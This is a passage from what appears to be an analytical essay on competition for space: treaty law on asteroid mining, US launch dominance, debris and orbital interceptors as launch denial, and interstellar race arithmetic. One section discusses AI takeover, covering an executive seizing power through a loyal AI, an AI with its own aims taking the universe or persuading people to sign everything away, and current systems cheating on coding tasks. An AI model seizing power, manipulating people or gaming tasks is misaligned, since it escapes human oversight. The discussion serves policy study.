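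The Accords also provide for safety zones, areas around an operation where others should avoid interfering. A zone around one drill is a sensible precaution, but zones grow with the operations inside them, and machines working over an entire asteroid would need a zone that covered all of it. Common Wealth treats the zones as areas of exclusion, and in May 2025 the Russian Federation objected to both the zones and the national laws on ownership.

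Russia accepts that extraction is a lawful use of space but denies that it can create ownership. It argues that a resource remains part of outer space even after someone has extracted and processed it. It would like governments to consider an international body to oversee mining, similar to the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining.

China's position is less definite. The Delegation of China told the same United Nations body that non-appropriation applies to resource activities and that new principles should prevent "depletive exploitation". It did not say who owns ice that a Chinese machine has extracted. Ari reports that experts do not expect China to pass a law like the American one, because such a law might inadvertently restrict the state's ownership of resources. Instead, China is signing agreements with other countries to work on a lunar research station,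 more than 170 agreements by Ari's count. If China came to lead in space, it could adopt the American reading without contradicting much of what it has said.

### What the United Nations is negotiating

These governments are trying to agree on principles in a working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group began its plan of work in 2023 and is due to finish in 2027. The committee has 110 members and works by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

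In July 2025, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), separated the text that members broadly supported from the provisions they still disputed. Members broadly agreed that mining must not amount to national appropriation, and that states should restore mined areas to their original condition as far as practicable. They had not agreed on whether extraction is itself appropriation, whether states may declare temporary safety zones, or whether miners must avoid destroying a celestial body. The American reading has since gained some support. Space Renaissance International noted in October 2025 that members had provisionally added wording on extraction to the main text.

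Governments still disagreed sharply about space resources in April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* transcripts. India, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, voiced concern about national laws that allow commercial exploitation of celestial bodies. The United States called it counterproductive to discuss sharing the benefits of resources that nobody has yet extracted on a large scale. At another meeting in the same session, the American delegate said that the existing framework works and that space needs no further binding agreements.

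The working group's chair, Steven Freeland, then reported a plan to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and seek consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations record. The parent committee's next session was not encouraging, as delegates could not agree on whether documents should refer to "developing countries" or to "countries in special situations", according to the Secure World Foundation (2026), which works on space policy.

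### One asteroid, then Mercury

Suppose an autocracy lands self-replicating machines on an unused asteroid, turns all of it into solar collectors, and then does the same to much of Mercury. Stone, in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, considers it unlikely that anyone would dismantle Mercury and has modelled the use of asteroids instead. Mercury is still a good test of how far the existing rules apply.

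| What the state does | Position in law |
|---|---|
| Lands machines on the asteroid and keeps ownership of them | Legal under Articles I and VIII |
| Declares the asteroid national territory | Illegal under Article II |
| Builds a military base on it | Illegal under Article IV |
| Digs up metal and uses it | Legal as a use of space, even on Russia's reading |
| Owns or sells the metal | Disputed |
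| Uses up the whole asteroid, or much of Mercury | Disputed, with no agreed rule |
| Collects sunlight in orbit around the Sun | Legal under Article I, with no stated limit |
| Keeps other states away from the site for good | Illegal under Article I |

Whether a state may use up the whole asteroid is a difficult question. If removing one tonne of metal is not appropriation, it is hard to see why removing the next would be. The Accords leave a little room here, because extraction that is not "inherently" appropriation might still become so in an extreme case. The state's opponents could also argue that consuming an entire body is the most complete form of appropriation "by means of use", and that it ends everyone else's free access. Both arguments seem strong, but no court has ruled on either.

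A state taking Mercury apart would also have to consult other countries if the work would interfere with their scientific missions or their own plans for the planet. It could hear their objections and continue. The draft principle on restoring mined sites would not stop it, because putting a planet back together is not practicable.

It is also unclear whether the state would own the collectors. Article VIII protects ownership of objects "launched into outer space", including those constructed on a celestial body, but its drafters were presumably thinking of bases that astronauts assemble from parts brought from Earth. A collector made entirely of Mercury's metal fits the wording less well. Freeland and Ahmed's draft leaves the registration of objects built from space resources for possible later work. On Russia's reading, the state would own the machines it sent but not the metal in the collectors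 they made. Nobody else would own the metal either, so no rival could demand that the state hand it over.

Possession could become ownership in practice at this stage. Once the machines have consumed the planet, there is no territory left for Article II to protect from national claims and no surface for other states to visit. Only a swarm of collectors remains, which one state built, operates and repairs. Article XII gives states a right to visit each other's installations on celestial bodies, but a collector orbiting the Sun is not on a celestial body. The state could still say that it had claimed no territory, which would be literally true.

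Sunlight would be even easier to take. Freeland and Ahmed's draft definition of space resources has a clause that would exclude solar energy, though it is still in brackets because members have not agreed on it. China wants the group to focus on physical resources such as lunar ice and leave solar energy to other frameworks. Russia would also exclude it, on the grounds that suitable rules already exist or are unnecessary. Sunlight is by far the largest resource in the solar system, though excluding it may be sensible for the missions of the next decade. A state that captured a tenth of it would break no specific rule, and a rival whose collectors were left in shade could appeal only to the general duty of due regard.

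### Common property or private property

Defenders of the commons see the treaty as protection against this kind of dominance. Common Wealth notes that the treaty's negotiators wanted to prevent either side in the Cold War from gaining an outsized strategic advantage, so they made space a neutral zone that belonged to no one and everyone. In the defenders' view, the benefits of space belong to all countries and to future generations, regardless of who has rockets now. They argue that the national laws and the Accords would transfer common wealth to a few firms, increasing corporate power and inequality on Earth.

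Defenders also point out that countries already manage other commons. At the April 2026 session, Greece suggested that the working group learn from the International Seabed Authority, the arrangements for Antarctica and the International Telecommunication Union, which manages radio frequencies and satellite positions. These examples are only partly encouraging. Russia praises the telecommunication union for promoting equitable access to orbits, but satellite positions now generally go to the first applicant. None of the three regimes has had to restrain a power that could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules.

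The word "commons" may have less legal force than it suggests. Mei, a legal scholar at Shenzhen University, finds that "global commons" has mostly been a political term. President Trump rejected it in a 2020 executive order, but Mei thinks states with plans for private mining need not be so wary of it. Mei suggests judging private extraction by a standard of non-exclusive use. That standard could presumably allow a mine that left room for others, but not a state's consumption of a whole planet.

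Supporters of property rights reply that common ownership encourages waste. If anyone may take a resource that nobody owns, each user has a reason to take as much as possible before the others do, whereas an owner has a reason to look after it. Space Renaissance International adds that companies and investors need to know that they will own what they extract, because public budgets cannot pay for a lasting human presence in space. It still wants states to consult each other to avoid depleting resources, but opposes a supranational authority that would license mining.

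Property rights might also prevent wars, because two powers that recognise a boundary between their asteroids know which acts would count as an attack. If both may use every asteroid, they have to argue about each one, and either may think the other is cheating. Russia argues instead that Article II prevents conflicts over territory in space by making all claims invalid. Both arguments have some force. Invalid claims are not worth fighting over while space is nearly empty, but Russia itself warns that good sites on the Moon are limited and that governments will need some way to decide whose mission goes first.

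Property rights in space could restrain a leader if governments allotted them in advance, as in the proposals for a treaty, but would give everyone a reason to race if the first user became the owner. Common Wealth describes a paper for the Adam Smith Institute in which Rebecca Lowe proposes something in between, with an international committee renting out plots of lunar land for limited periods to people who can improve them.

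The narrow reading of Article II, which the Accords support, would probably suit a leading power best. A weaker state cannot reserve an asteroid for later, because nobody may own one in advance, but whoever mines it first keeps the metal. A power that used its head start to build nearly all the solar collectors would therefore have a respectable legal claim to them. The United States and its partners adopted the rule to encourage their own companies, but an autocracy that overtook them could rely on it just as well.

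### Whether any present rule would bind a superintelligent power

So far the argument has assumed that governments will still care about the law. *On owning galaxies* gives reasons to doubt this. It describes property rights as entries in government databases that last only as long as someone has the power to enforce them. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. Similarly, a chief executive who had made a superintelligent AI loyal to himself would not resign just because the board had a document entitling it to dismiss him.

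The essay expects an AI with aims of its own to be no more respectful. It might take the universe for itself, or stay within the law and persuade people to sign everything away. Even an AI that cared about people would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth it found. *Dos Capital* makes the related point that forecasts in which wise investors end up owning galaxies implicitly assume that everyone will respect private property forever and on any scale.

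The longest reply to the essay defends the survival of property as only one possibility among many. Its author thinks a chief executive would find it very hard to seize control through the company's AI. The executive would have to replace the staff who train the models with loyal and extremely competent people, then have them alter every important model over several months. The plan would also require that nobody alert the government and that the company have too large a lead for any rival to intervene. Most of the officials and business leaders whose cooperation he needed would want to keep the existing order, in which they are already rich.

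Other commenters were not convinced. One asked whether a whole company might turn its AI against the rest of the world, which would not require anyone to deceive colleagues. Another, in *On owning galaxies*, described how an executive could prepare a coup through steps that each looked harmless, such as keeping the ability to replace the public document that tells the AI how to behave. Several doubted that AI would reliably follow such a document, and one pointed out that current systems still cheat on programming tasks.

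The reply is much less reassuring about an autocracy, because it relies on employees who can resign or inform the authorities, on shareholders, and on a government that the executive does not control. A dictator who already commands the courts, the police and the AI laboratories faces few of these obstacles. International law could restrain such a ruler only through pressure from other countries.

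That pressure could still matter. *On owning galaxies* observes that countries benefit from international law because following it is often better for them than war, and that several AIs might respect each other's property for the same reason. As long as rivals can seriously damage each other, an existing rule helps them coordinate. If governments already agree that annexing Mercury is illegal, an annexation gives the others a clear signal to act together. But the rule on solar collectors is so vague that they might still be arguing about it when the swarm was finished. Non-appropriation might therefore hold for a long time among roughly equal powers, but it might barely restrain a power strong enough to ignore the others.

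### Whether to work on the rules now

Work on space governance before superintelligence could be wasted if a dominant power would ignore the law. The working group's progress supports this worry, since it has given itself five years to produce principles that members expect to be non-binding, and a fast-growing industry might double dozens of times in that period. Superintelligent advisers might also write better rules than today's diplomats, who know little about the machines they would be regulating.

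Waiting can also make agreement harder, as the history of the Moon Agreement suggests. Its drafters left the details of sharing until mining was about to become feasible. Mining now looks closer, and the United States, which has companies planning to do it, argues that discussing shared benefits is premature. Once large-scale mining begins, the countries doing it will have even more to lose from a generous rule. But early negotiation does not guarantee success, since the agreement had failed to attract the spacefaring powers decades before anyone could have mined the Moon.

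National laws passed now might also influence how future AI systems behave. If developers keep instructing their systems to obey the law, as the longest reply to *On owning galaxies* predicts, those working for American, Japanese or Emirati firms would follow laws that recognise ownership of extracted resources, even if philosophers or later governments disagreed with those laws. A legislature could affect the systems' behaviour by limiting the right to bodies below a certain size, or to a certain fraction of each body. Instructing AI systems to obey the law would offer no protection in a dictatorship whose ruler could change the law at will.

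Early rules could do harm if they were bad and hard to change. Parrack writes that he long opposed serious governance of space because it might lock in mistakes or lead to tyranny. He has since become more open to it, partly because he now thinks preventing catastrophes will matter a great deal even to advanced civilisations, and that a defensive advantage in space would not be enough to prevent them. He also thinks good governance may be attainable, with definitions of catastrophe and tyranny that people could amend later.

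The most useful early work may therefore be on narrow questions in which nobody yet has much money at stake. Governments could decide whether the duty of due regard limits how much sunlight one state may intercept, and whether consuming an entire celestial body counts as appropriating it. No state has a swarm of solar collectors to protect, and only a few companies have plans for asteroids, so most governments would give up very little today by agreeing on clear answers.

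## Whether a leader could keep rivals out of space

Rules about asteroids and sunlight matter only to powers that can reach space. Until somebody has factories there, every craft has to launch from the ground and climb through low orbit, where a stronger power might be able to destroy it. A leader that could prevent rivals from leaving Earth or operating in space, which is called launch denial, could turn a lead of a year or two into a monopoly. Launch denial would push the exponent in the contest formula far above 1. If every power can launch, the leader has to share the solar system with whoever follows, and its head start gains it only what it builds in the meantime.

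### Who can launch most

The United States is far ahead in launch capacity, almost entirely because of SpaceX. The company made about 165 orbital launches in 2025, against about 90 for all of China and fewer than 20 for Russia. The gap in mass is wider. SpaceX put over 2,200 tons into orbit that year, more than 80% of the world total, according to the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026). Everyone else, including SpaceX's American competitors, therefore launched at most about 550 tons. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) puts SpaceX's share of the world's payload slightly lower, at nearly 80%, and its share of American launches at 94%. SpaceX reached its 50th launch of 2026 in late April, a pace of about 160 for the year, according to JBizNews' *SpaceX Tightens Its Grip on the Rocket Launch Market* (2026).

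Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX is developing, could widen the gap. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why it could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once it is flying. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has forecast that the company will carry 99% of the mass sent to space. According to Geekspin's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will carry 99% of Earth's cargo to space*, his forecast requires Starship to fly several times a day, but would hold even if everyone else tripled their launch rate. The arithmetic is correct, assuming 150 tonnes a flight and no other SpaceX launches once Starship is in service.

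| Situation | SpaceX, tonnes a year | Everyone else, tonnes a year | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,200 | 550 | 80% |
| 145 Starship flights a year | 21,750 | 550 | 97.5% |
| One flight a day | 54,750 | 550 | 99% |
| Three flights a day, others triple | 164,250 | 1,650 | 99% |
| The same, plus a Chinese equivalent once a week | 164,250 | 9,450 | 95% |

When Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* came out in May 2026, American regulators had approved 145 Starship flights a year. Starship had flown 11 times by early 2026. SpaceX could catch the booster, which is the lower stage, and had flown one booster twice, but it had not yet caught or reused an upper stage. The upper stage needs a heat shield that survives temperatures above 1,400°C without expensive repairs, which Musk has called the biggest remaining problem. In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship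 achieves rapid reuse in mid-2030 and makes about 1,095 flights in 2031, or three a day. A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought this was far too optimistic and put the chance of even daily flights by 2032 below 5%.

China's nearest equivalent is Long March 9, a rocket designed to lift 150 tonnes, which Forethought expects to fly for the first time between 2030 and 2033. Europe, Japan and India have no comparable programme. If China flew it once a week, the American share of launch capacity would still be about 95%, but America's rivals could lift nearly six times as much as without it. A country's ability to settle space depends more on how much it can launch than on its share of the total. The heaviest replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg considered weighs 500 tonnes, about as much as everyone except SpaceX put into orbit in 2025. Sending it on to an asteroid would require launching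 much more mass in fuel, but a country could do that with a tiny fraction of the world's launch capacity, provided nobody shot its rockets down.

Orbital data centres are the only foreseeable commercial use that could fill so many rockets. SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million data centre satellites, and Google plans to put its own AI chips in orbit. China has launched 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation and used them to run an AI model from Alibaba. Musk says space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Forethought thinks that, without transformative AI, orbital data centres probably won't hold a meaningful share of the world's computing power before 2030, but could account for much or even most of the capacity companies add in the 2030s. If so, ordinary customers would pay for a launch fleet that a government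 could later use for other purposes.

### China's factories and America's rockets

China has the advantage in manufacturing. It produces close to 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value, against about 17% for the United States. It also makes more than half the world's steel and installs more than half of all new industrial robots. If AI and robots let factories build more factories, China would start from a larger industrial base than the United States.

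Parrack and Davidson discuss whether a lead in space could make up for this. At first, it could hardly do so through production, because space industry is so small. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* that it makes up about 0.6% of the world economy, much of it services such as communications and navigation. It would have to double more than seven times to match today's world output, and China's factories would be growing too. Space industry could eventually grow faster than industry on Earth, because some orbits offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the ground does, and because waste heat will limit growth on Earth.

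China could also use its factories to build rockets. In *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) argue that a long war in orbit will favor the side whose industry can keep launching. They think the American military depends on too few suppliers and buys too slowly. An American lead in launch might therefore last only until China can mass-produce a good reusable rocket. The United States could use that time to outbuild China in space, or to stop China from launching at all.

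### Occupying the best places

A leader could make space more expensive for its rivals without using force, by occupying scarce locations first. Stone and colleagues call this soft lock-out. The leader might fill the sunniest orbits with its data centres and take the best sites on the Moon. The Hoover Institution warns that the first country with a lasting presence on the Moon could block competitors from critical areas. China plans to land astronauts there before 2030 and to establish a research station with Russia at the lunar south pole before 2035.

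Stone and colleagues estimate that building a comparable presence in space would cost about $1 trillion, and that soft lock-out would add $49–73 billion. A government prepared to spend a trillion dollars would probably pay the extra 5–7%.

### Filling low orbit with debris

A more destructive strategy would be to send out the leader's own craft and then fill low orbit with debris so that nobody could follow. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) investigates whether debris could block launches, either by accident or on purpose. It models low orbit as a shell between 250 and 1,250 km up, with fragments spread evenly through it. A rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres takes about 500 seconds to cross the shell, and

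expected fatal hits = density of fragments × cross-section × relative speed × crossing time

A rocket's chance of getting through the debris is e^(−N), where N is the expected number of fatal hits. Based on how often debris destroys satellites, the study estimates that one rocket in two million launches would be lost at present. The risk is this low because a rocket takes only minutes to cross the region where satellites spend years.

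The accidental danger is Kessler syndrome, a runaway process in which collisions produce fragments that cause more collisions. Forethought thinks this is more likely than not within about ten years of an industrial explosion if nobody gets much better at avoiding or clearing debris. Debris would badly damage satellites, but rockets could probably still leave Earth. If debris became 500,000 times as dangerous as it is today, near the bad end of the study's range, 78% of rockets would get through and each successful launch would cost about 28% more. If it became 5 million times as dangerous, the worst end of the range, only about 8% would get through.

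Someone doing this deliberately could launch sand or metal pellets about a millimetre across, which do the most damage for their mass.

| Debris in low orbit | Expected fatal hits per launch | Launches needed for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.0000005 | 1 |
| After a severe accidental cascade | 0.25 | 1 |
| 58,000 tonnes of pellets | 10 | 15,000 |
| 580,000 tonnes of pellets | 100 | 2 × 10⁴³ |

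The study puts the mass of the pellets at 6,000 and 60,000 tons. These figures appear to be ten times too low, because its formula gives 5.8 × 10⁸ kg, or 580,000 tonnes, for 100 hits. At $1,000 a kilogram, launching the corrected amounts of 58,000 and 580,000 tonnes would cost about $58 billion and $580 billion. The study projects that launch prices could fall to about 2% of present levels in 15 years, so cost might not be an obstacle for long. But even the smaller amount would fill nearly 400 Starships, and rivals would have time to notice, attack the launch sites or launch their own craft. The debris would also ruin the attacker's satellites, and the attacker would have to keep replacing it as it fell back to Earth.

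Forethought's main reason for optimism is shielding. As debris increases, the number of launches needed for one success grows exponentially, but the shielding needed grows only in proportion to the debris. If a rocket can expect 100 fatal hits, a shield that stops 99% of them reduces the expected number to one, and more than a third of launches succeed. A thin outer sheet can shatter a fast-moving fragment, which spreads the impact over much more of the wall behind it. That wall would have to be about 0.66 cm thick to stop a fragment one centimetre across, and the walls of a rocket's fuel tanks are already about 0.5 cm thick. An attacker might find a material that didn't shatter. The wall would then have to be 4.6 cm thick, and a Falcon 9, which weighs about 30 tons without fuel, would need some 75 tons of armour. Larger rockets could carry such armour more easily.

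The study concludes that the rockets would more likely than not get through. If its mass figures are indeed ten times too low, blocking launches would be even harder. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, a shorter version, adds that there may be much better ways to block launches, and that militaries have probably already considered them in connection with nuclear missiles.

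### Interceptors in orbit

The United States is planning to use one such method for a different purpose, missile defence. President Trump's Golden Dome programme is supposed to include large numbers of orbiting interceptors that can hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea to a 1961 Air Force programme and describes the present plan as more or less a revival of Brilliant Pebbles, which came out of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. FPRI notes that the launches Brilliant Pebbles needed were extremely demanding by the standards of the 1980s and early 1990s. Reusable rockets have since made such launches much more affordable.

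Satellites would detect a launch and send the missile's path to an interceptor in orbit, which would try to hit the missile. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* says this constellation does not yet exist, though companies want to build it. In September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink publicly confirmed that the United States has other weapons in orbit, but he did not say what they were. *Spacepower without ownership* (Moalem, 2026) says he was the first Pentagon official to confirm this publicly.

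A rocket carrying mining robots climbs much as a nuclear missile does, but it generally burns for longer and leaves from a well-known site, so it may be easier to shoot down. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that a few states with interceptors that can do this could control who reaches space, much as naval powers once used gunboats to control trade.

Analysts doubt that Golden Dome could stop a large nuclear attack. CGSR (2025), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that the system cannot fully protect the American homeland. The centre sees Golden Dome's main value as deterring limited nuclear strikes, because an attacker would need a large salvo to get through. *The "Golden Dome"*, the abstract of a talk at a physicists' meeting, describes boost-phase defence from space as technically challenging and enormous in scale. An interceptor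 in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it is usually far from any particular launch site. If one interceptor in 500 were close enough at any moment, stopping a single rocket would take 500 interceptors, and stopping ten launched together would take 5,000.

Stone and colleagues estimate that a system for attempting "hard lock-out", their term for using force to keep rivals out of space, would cost $150–390 billion to set up and about $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. For comparison, they cite an estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years for Golden Dome. The 20-year cost of hard lock-out is four times the setup cost, which is consistent with replacing the whole constellation every five years. The estimate assumes that rivals launch from today's fixed sites, so the cost might be considerably higher against a rival that could launch from ships or many small sites.

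A blockade can tolerate more failures than a missile shield, because letting through one warhead in ten could kill millions, while stopping nine cargoes in ten still destroys most of the rival's investment. But the rival can keep launching. If interceptors destroy 90% of its rockets, it needs 22 launches for a 90% chance of getting at least one through. If they destroy 99%, it needs about 230. One success might be enough if the cargo could replicate itself and was far enough away, or well enough hidden, to survive while it grew.

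The American system might never be finished. General Mike Guetlein, who directs the programme, has warned that uncertainty over a $350 billion Pentagon funding request could slow it down (Albon 2026, *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome*). A former defence official doubts that it will outlast Trump's presidency, partly because of its price and its close association with him (Waterman 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

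### How rivals could respond

Parrack and Davidson discuss jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as ways for rivals to fight back. Interceptors have only minutes to act and depend on other satellites for warning, so a rival might defeat them by interrupting their communications without destroying any satellites. Jamming has worked against Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, but not reliably. SpaceX largely overcame Russian jamming in Ukraine in 2022 with software updates, Forethought reports. In 2026, Iranian jamming caused Starlink connections in the affected area to lose more than 80% of their data. SpaceX reduced the losses to about 10% in some areas but never fully restored service. Hackers can also attack ground stations, as in 2022, when an attack on the operator Viasat disabled thousands of satellite modems across Europe.

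Shooting satellites down one at a time is expensive because an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, while a mass-produced satellite costs a few million. The owner of the constellation could therefore afford to replace its losses. A ground-based laser could fire repeatedly and might blind a satellite's sensors without creating debris, but it would have to work before the interceptors were needed and would itself be a target. A rival can also use small craft to disable satellites at close range, which China, Russia and the United States are all learning to do. In October 2026 a Russian satellite followed a commercial radar satellite for several days, at times from only a few kilometres away. The company tracking the encounter found no proof of hostile intent, which shows how hard it would be to decide when to shoot.

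A nuclear explosion in orbit would affect far more satellites at once. An American test in 1962 disabled six satellites (four American, one British and one Soviet), according to *Space Security*. A country with few satellites would lose little in orbit by setting one off, but it would break the Outer Space Treaty and could expect severe retaliation.

Launch sites may be the leader's weakest point. Interceptors in low orbit need constant replacement, so a rival that destroyed the sites could wait for the blockade to fail. The leader could also destroy its rival's sites. The two would then be at war on Earth, and neither would need interceptors to keep the other out of space.

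The prospect of such a war could also protect a rival's access to space. A nuclear power could more credibly threaten war over a blockade than over a distant asteroid, and it might act before the constellation was complete. The same hardware would defend against missiles and block cargo rockets, so a government watching a rival build it couldn't be sure that its nuclear deterrent or its access to space would survive.

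### Building the weapons without using them

Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. One likely reason is that the first interception of a cargo rocket would be an act of war against a country that had attacked nobody. Another is that the United States would have a lot to lose. *Space war looms* (Novelly, 2026) describes the country as unprepared for the consequences of a war in space, which would disrupt satellites used for financial transactions and navigation. A government that already had nearly all the world's launch capacity might see little reason to take that risk.

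Interceptors could affect the division of space without being fired, because a rival would bargain knowing that the leader might use them. Parrack and Davidson suggest that American dominance in space launch could shape a grand bargain with China even if no space race takes place.

Stone and colleagues give about a 10% chance that power in space will reflect power on Earth. They give about 85% to the first mover building a large industrial lead in space, slightly extended by lock-out, that a well-resourced rival could still close. The remaining 5% or so goes to hard lock-out giving the leader a decisive strategic advantage. These percentages are judgements. A decisive blockade would have to last until industry in space could outgrow the rest of the world. If that took seven doublings and space industry doubled every year, the blockade would have to hold for seven years, while the rival also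 gained better AI and new weapons. If space industry doubled every month, the blockade might need to hold for only seven months. Decisive lock-out is much more plausible if space industry grows that fast.

### What this means for autocracies

An autocracy that led in both launch and AI would have the best chance of keeping rivals out of space. Parrack expects restraint from the United States, but a ruler who didn't depend on voters or commercial satellite operators might not show it. China would first have to overcome the American lead in launch. A regime that took power in Washington after the interceptors were in orbit would inherit them, along with authority over the company that does most of the world's launching. It would still face nuclear-armed rivals, so it would do best to act while they were unsure whether the interceptors were a missile shield or a blockade.

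An autocracy nearly equal to the leader could probably keep its access to space. It could launch in large salvos, attack satellites and launch sites, and threaten a war the leader would not want. Its position would be weakest if it waited until the leader had finished an effective constellation of interceptors and was improving it faster than the autocracy could improve its rockets. It would therefore have good reason to establish some industry beyond low orbit early, even at a loss. It could also build its own interceptors, and each side could then keep the other out of space. Neither could expect a monopoly, so both would have a strong reason to agree on shares.

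A leader could exclude an autocracy with little launch capacity without weapons by refusing to sell it space on rockets. Russia could use its nuclear arsenal to resist, and North Korea could do the same with its much smaller one. Either could also threaten to make low orbit unusable for everyone else by filling it with debris, which Forethought considers a more plausible weapon for an isolated regime than for a major trading power. Such a threat might win the regime money or a promised share of what others bring back, but to put a factory on an asteroid, it would still have to buy launches from a willing seller, most likely China.

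## Whether a head start survives interstellar distances

Suppose nobody manages a blockade, and a rival launches its first settlement craft ten years after the leader. By Ord's figures, the expansion of space would put only two billionths of the reachable universe beyond the rival's reach during that delay. But the rival could still lose all of it if the leader's craft arrive everywhere first.

Discussions of delay often mix up these two losses. Ellery cites an estimate that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies prevents about 10¹⁴ potential human lives. The supercluster's size makes this number enormous, but a delay that affects every power equally doesn't change their shares. Ellery also remarks that the first to colonise the galaxy would have access to its sites without competition. This advantage matters much more to rival states, but it lasts only while the first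 craft stay ahead.

### How soon a faster craft catches up

Let the leader's craft travel at speed v₁, and let the rival's leave T years later at a higher speed v₂. After t years the leader's craft have covered a distance of v₁t and the rival's v₂(t − T). These are equal when t = v₂T / (v₂ − v₁), and multiplying by v₁ gives the distance at which the rival draws level:

d = v₁v₂T / (v₂ − v₁)

With speeds as fractions of light speed and T in years, d is in light years.

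| Leader's speed (% of light speed) | Rival's speed (% of light speed) | Head start | Distance at which they draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 years | 0.11 light years |
| 50 | 52 | 10 years | 130 light years |
| 50 | 52 | 1,000 years | 13,000 light years |
| 99 | 99.9 | 10 years | 1,100 light years |
| 99 | 99.0001 | 10 years | 9.8 million light years |
| 99 | 99 | 10 years | Never |

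The top row shows why an early, low-energy launch may be worth little. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that accelerating a 10 kg probe to 1% of light speed takes about as much energy as a square kilometre of solar collectors produces in a few hours. Almost any power with industry in space could supply that much. But a rival's probe travelling ten times as fast would overtake it about a fortieth of the way to the nearest star.

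If the leader travels at 50% of light speed and the rival at 52%, the leader would reach some 33,000 stars first, based on Barlow's count of 15,000 within 100 light years. The rival could be first to the rest of the Milky Way and to every other galaxy. Even a lead that lasted for 1,100 light years would extend only about a hundredth of the way across the Milky Way.

To reach half of the reachable universe first, the leader would have to stay ahead for about 13 billion light years, or 79% of the distance to the edge. With a ten-year head start and craft travelling close to light speed, it could do that only if the rival's craft were less than a quarter of a metre per second faster. If the speeds were exactly equal, the rival would arrive everywhere ten years after the leader.

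### Whether to launch or wait

A power that launches too early can also be overtaken by its own later craft. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, recalls a 1944 story by A. E. van Vogt in which travellers spend 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and find that people who left after them have already settled it. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) postulates that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will arrive sooner with better equipment. The paper stresses that this is not a theorem and that there will eventually be a best time to launch.

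Heller calculates when waiting for a faster craft leads to an earlier arrival. If top speeds double every h years, a trip that would take τ years today takes τ/2^(t/h) years for someone who waits t years before leaving. Waiting leads to an earlier arrival if τ is more than about 1.44 times h. From a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 spacecraft, top speeds doubled about every 15 years, so on that trend waiting helps only if the trip would take more than about 22 years at today's speeds. The trend can't continue near light speed, so Heller also models growth in the energy given to the craft. For a ten-gram sail bound for Alpha Centauri, waiting no longer helps once the sail can reach 19.6% of light speed.

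Trips to other galaxies take millions or billions of years, so tiny improvements are worth waiting for. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the condition for a journey of length L:

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > T

A craft crossing a billion light years at near light speed will arrive sooner if it launches a year later, provided the delay adds more than a billionth of light speed to its speed. Sandberg concludes that rational competitors may wait to launch until their technology is mature. With transformative AI, that could happen within decades of the first space factories, or sooner.

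However, the leader can launch more than once, for example sending one fleet at 50% of light speed and another at 52% when it learns how. A rival that passes the first fleet gains nothing if the second is still ahead of it. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, a power with a Dyson swarm would have enough energy to repeat the whole launch many times. The head start that matters is therefore the time between one power's first launch at the highest speed anyone will ever achieve and its rival's first launch at that speed. A power that launches its first craft decades before its rival could still lose the race if the rival reaches that speed first.

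Physics may set the same top speed for everyone, but engineers could disagree about what it is. The gas between the stars hits a fast craft like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, while a metre-long cylinder with a front of one square centimetre could travel at about 99.995%. If the leader launched cubes, a rival that launched cylinders ten years later would overtake it after about 3,000 light years.

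### Sending improvements after the fleet

A leader could also try to upgrade craft that have already left. Barlow imagines colonies receiving new designs by radio or, if radio can't carry enough data, from small craft that fly ten times as fast as the probes.

Suppose the leader's craft travel at half of light speed, and ten years after launch both powers discover how to reach 52%. The rival launches at once. The leader radios the design to its fleet, and the message reaches a star ten light years away just as the leader's first craft arrive. The rival's craft get there about nine years later. The leader stays ahead if its machines can build and launch a faster craft within those nine years, but not if they need the 1,000 years that Barlow allows for building a factory and new probes.

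Upgrades work best for a slow fleet that stops often. A craft coasting between galaxies has no asteroids to mine and no factory to build a better engine. A message sent ten years after launch takes 990 years to catch a fleet moving at 99% of light speed. Barlow also warns that colonies able to accept updates are more vulnerable to computer viruses, which a rival might send.

### When the richer power arrives first everywhere

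If two powers launch at the same moment, a difference in resources can have the same effect as a head start. Sandberg assumes that each turns a fraction f of its matter into craft and converts the rest into energy to propel them. If nothing is wasted, the craft travel at

v = c√(1 − f²)

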